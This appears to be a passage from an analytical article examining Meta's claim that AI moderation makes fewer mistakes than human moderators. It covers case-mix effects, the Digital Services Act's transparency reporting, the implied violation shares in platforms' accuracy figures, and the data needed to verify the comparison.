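Another gap concerns the languages used in the tests. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier ones covered about 80 languages. That figure doesn't show how accurate the systems are in each language. Soon after the March announcement, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions, raised this problem in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues). They welcomed the possible benefits,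 including better moderation in languages with few resources, but urged Meta to publish its test results and show how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones.

### How equal ability could produce a 13% gap

A small difference in the share of hard posts would be enough to produce Meta's 13% figure. Suppose people and AI are equally able, each wrong on 2% of easy posts and 20% of hard ones. If hard posts make up 16.7% of the people's work and 13.1% of the AI's, the AI's overall error rate will be 13% lower.

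| Per 10,000 posts | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hard posts | 1,670 | 1,310 |
| Mistakes on hard posts | 334 | 262 |
| Mistakes on easy posts | 167 | 174 |
| All mistakes | 501 | 436 |

The AI makes 13% fewer mistakes than people (an error rate of 4.4%, compared with 5.0%), although it would do no better than them on the same posts. The two rates are so close that few managers would suspect a problem with the comparison.

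Nothing Meta has published shows that its test had this flaw. The flaw could also understate the AI's advantage. If the AI judged harder posts than people did, its real advantage would be larger than 13%.

The March claim of 60% fewer mistakes is harder to explain by case mix, because it would take a much larger difference, though not an impossible one. If 16.7% of the people's posts were hard, an equally able AI would make 60% fewer mistakes only if none of its posts were hard. But if Meta compared the AI with people working on a heavily filtered queue in which half the posts were hard, the people would be wrong 11% of the time, and an equally able AI with 13.1% hard posts would make 60% fewer mistakes.

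### What European law requires

Article 15(1)(e) of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation, and Article 42(2)(c) requires the largest platforms to break the figures down by official EU language. Implementing Regulation 2024/2835 provides a common template that includes accuracy, precision and recall. The law doesn't require platforms to report the accuracy of human decisions, so a platform can comply without revealing how often its human moderators are wrong.

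The first reports in the common format were due in late February 2026. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) says that people can now easily compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms. The figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected for the second half of 2025 show that accuracy is much harder to compare.

If the three measures describe the same set of items, they also determine what share of those items broke the rules. Let v be that share, A the accuracy, P the precision and R the recall. Missed violations make up v(1 − R) of all items, and wrongful removals make up vR(1 − P)/P. These are all the mistakes, so they add up to 1 − A, which gives

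v = (1 − A) / [1 − R + R(1 − P)/P].

The last column of the table shows the results of applying this formula to the published figures. Some results are rough because the platforms rounded their numbers.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | about 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
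| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible (over 100%) |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube (ads) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |

The platforms seem to have tested their systems on very different sets of content. In TikTok's figures, 96% of the content breaks its rules. That is implausibly high for everything on TikTok, so the figures probably describe posts that its systems or users had already flagged. Facebook's figures are closer to what a sample of all posts would produce. TikTok's recall of 94% and Facebook's 52% therefore don't show that TikTok catches a larger share of the violations on its platform than Facebook does.

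Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same items. With 94% precision and 95% recall, accuracy must be at least about 89.6%, but Snapchat reported 84%. It may have averaged results from different systems or countries in different ways, or made a mistake. Other platforms may have combined their results in similar ways, in which case the implied shares are wrong for them too.

Few platforms followed the rule on languages. Facebook and Instagram reported figures for all 24 official EU languages, and X for seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither. Snapchat explained that it does not generally track the language of content. Trujillo and colleagues describe LinkedIn's figures inconsistently, as covering 22 languages in one place and as broken down by country in another. Meta's language figures could help test its employees' complaint,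 but only for automated decisions in EU languages, and the first set predates the March announcement.

Platforms' own accounts of which decisions people made are also inconsistent. The EU keeps a public database in which platforms must record each moderation decision. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their transparency reports but recorded no decision in the database as fully automated. X recorded nearly all of its decisions as not automated, although it made many of them almost instantly. Outsiders would therefore have trouble identifying human decisions in order to check their accuracy.

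### Are there any figures for people?

None of the figures in the table measures human accuracy. Meta separately publishes a precision figure, but it combines automated systems and human reviewers without a breakdown. Other platforms could publish human error rates, but the EU's accuracy requirement gives them no reason to.

Facebook's published figures probably can't be used to work out the precision of its human moderators. Its automated moderation had a reported precision of 96% in the second half of 2025, and the precision of all Facebook removals was a little over 90% in the third quarter. If the overall figure was exactly 90% and machines made 70% of removals, people's precision would be 76%. If machines made 90% of removals, it would be 36%, which is difficult to believe. The two figures probably cover different things, since one is for the EU and the other is worldwide, and Meta may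 have counted different kinds of action. Even a correct figure for people would measure their precision only on the posts that machines had left to them.

In 2019, experts asked Facebook to publish precision and recall for people as well as machines. They also wanted it to publish how often it reversed decisions on appeal, but not as its only measure of accuracy. Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate measures like precision and recall, although according to Davy it already used them internally. Meta has since met part of the request. It began publishing overall precision in December 2025, and its EU reports include recall for automated systems. It still doesn't publish separate figures for people, which are needed to judge a claim that AI makes fewer mistakes.

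### What would make the claims checkable

Meta could make its comparison checkable without publishing any users' posts. Outsiders would need to know the following:

- How many posts were in the test, how Meta chose them, and whether people and the AI judged the same ones.
- How many violations and permitted posts each side judged correctly and incorrectly, and how often only one of them was right. These counts would give the error rates behind the 13% and allow a same-case comparison.
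- Who the reviewers were, what information they had, and whether they saw the AI's answer first.
- Who set the reference answers, how often they disagreed, and whether the AI had learned from their earlier decisions.
- Which version of which model took the test, and when.
- The results for each language and policy area, with confidence intervals.

The last item needs the most data, but a company of Meta's size could manage the amount. Suppose people are wrong on 10% of posts and the AI on 8.7%, and exactly one of them is wrong on 10% of posts. An average result would then be statistically significant at the usual 5% level with about 2,300 posts. Repeating the test in all 24 official EU languages would take about 55,000 posts. If the error rates were 2% and 1.74%, which is also 13% fewer mistakes, and exactly one side was wrong on 2% of posts, each language would need about 11,400 posts.

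Published totals would still depend on Meta's account of how it ran the test, so someone outside the company should check a sample of the posts and labels. The Oversight Board's co-chairs have offered to assess the systems independently. Researchers may also be able to use Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms. Davy suggests they could use it to examine platforms' internal accuracy measures. Obtaining the human and AI decisions on each test post, along with the reference answers, would let them recalculate the 13%.
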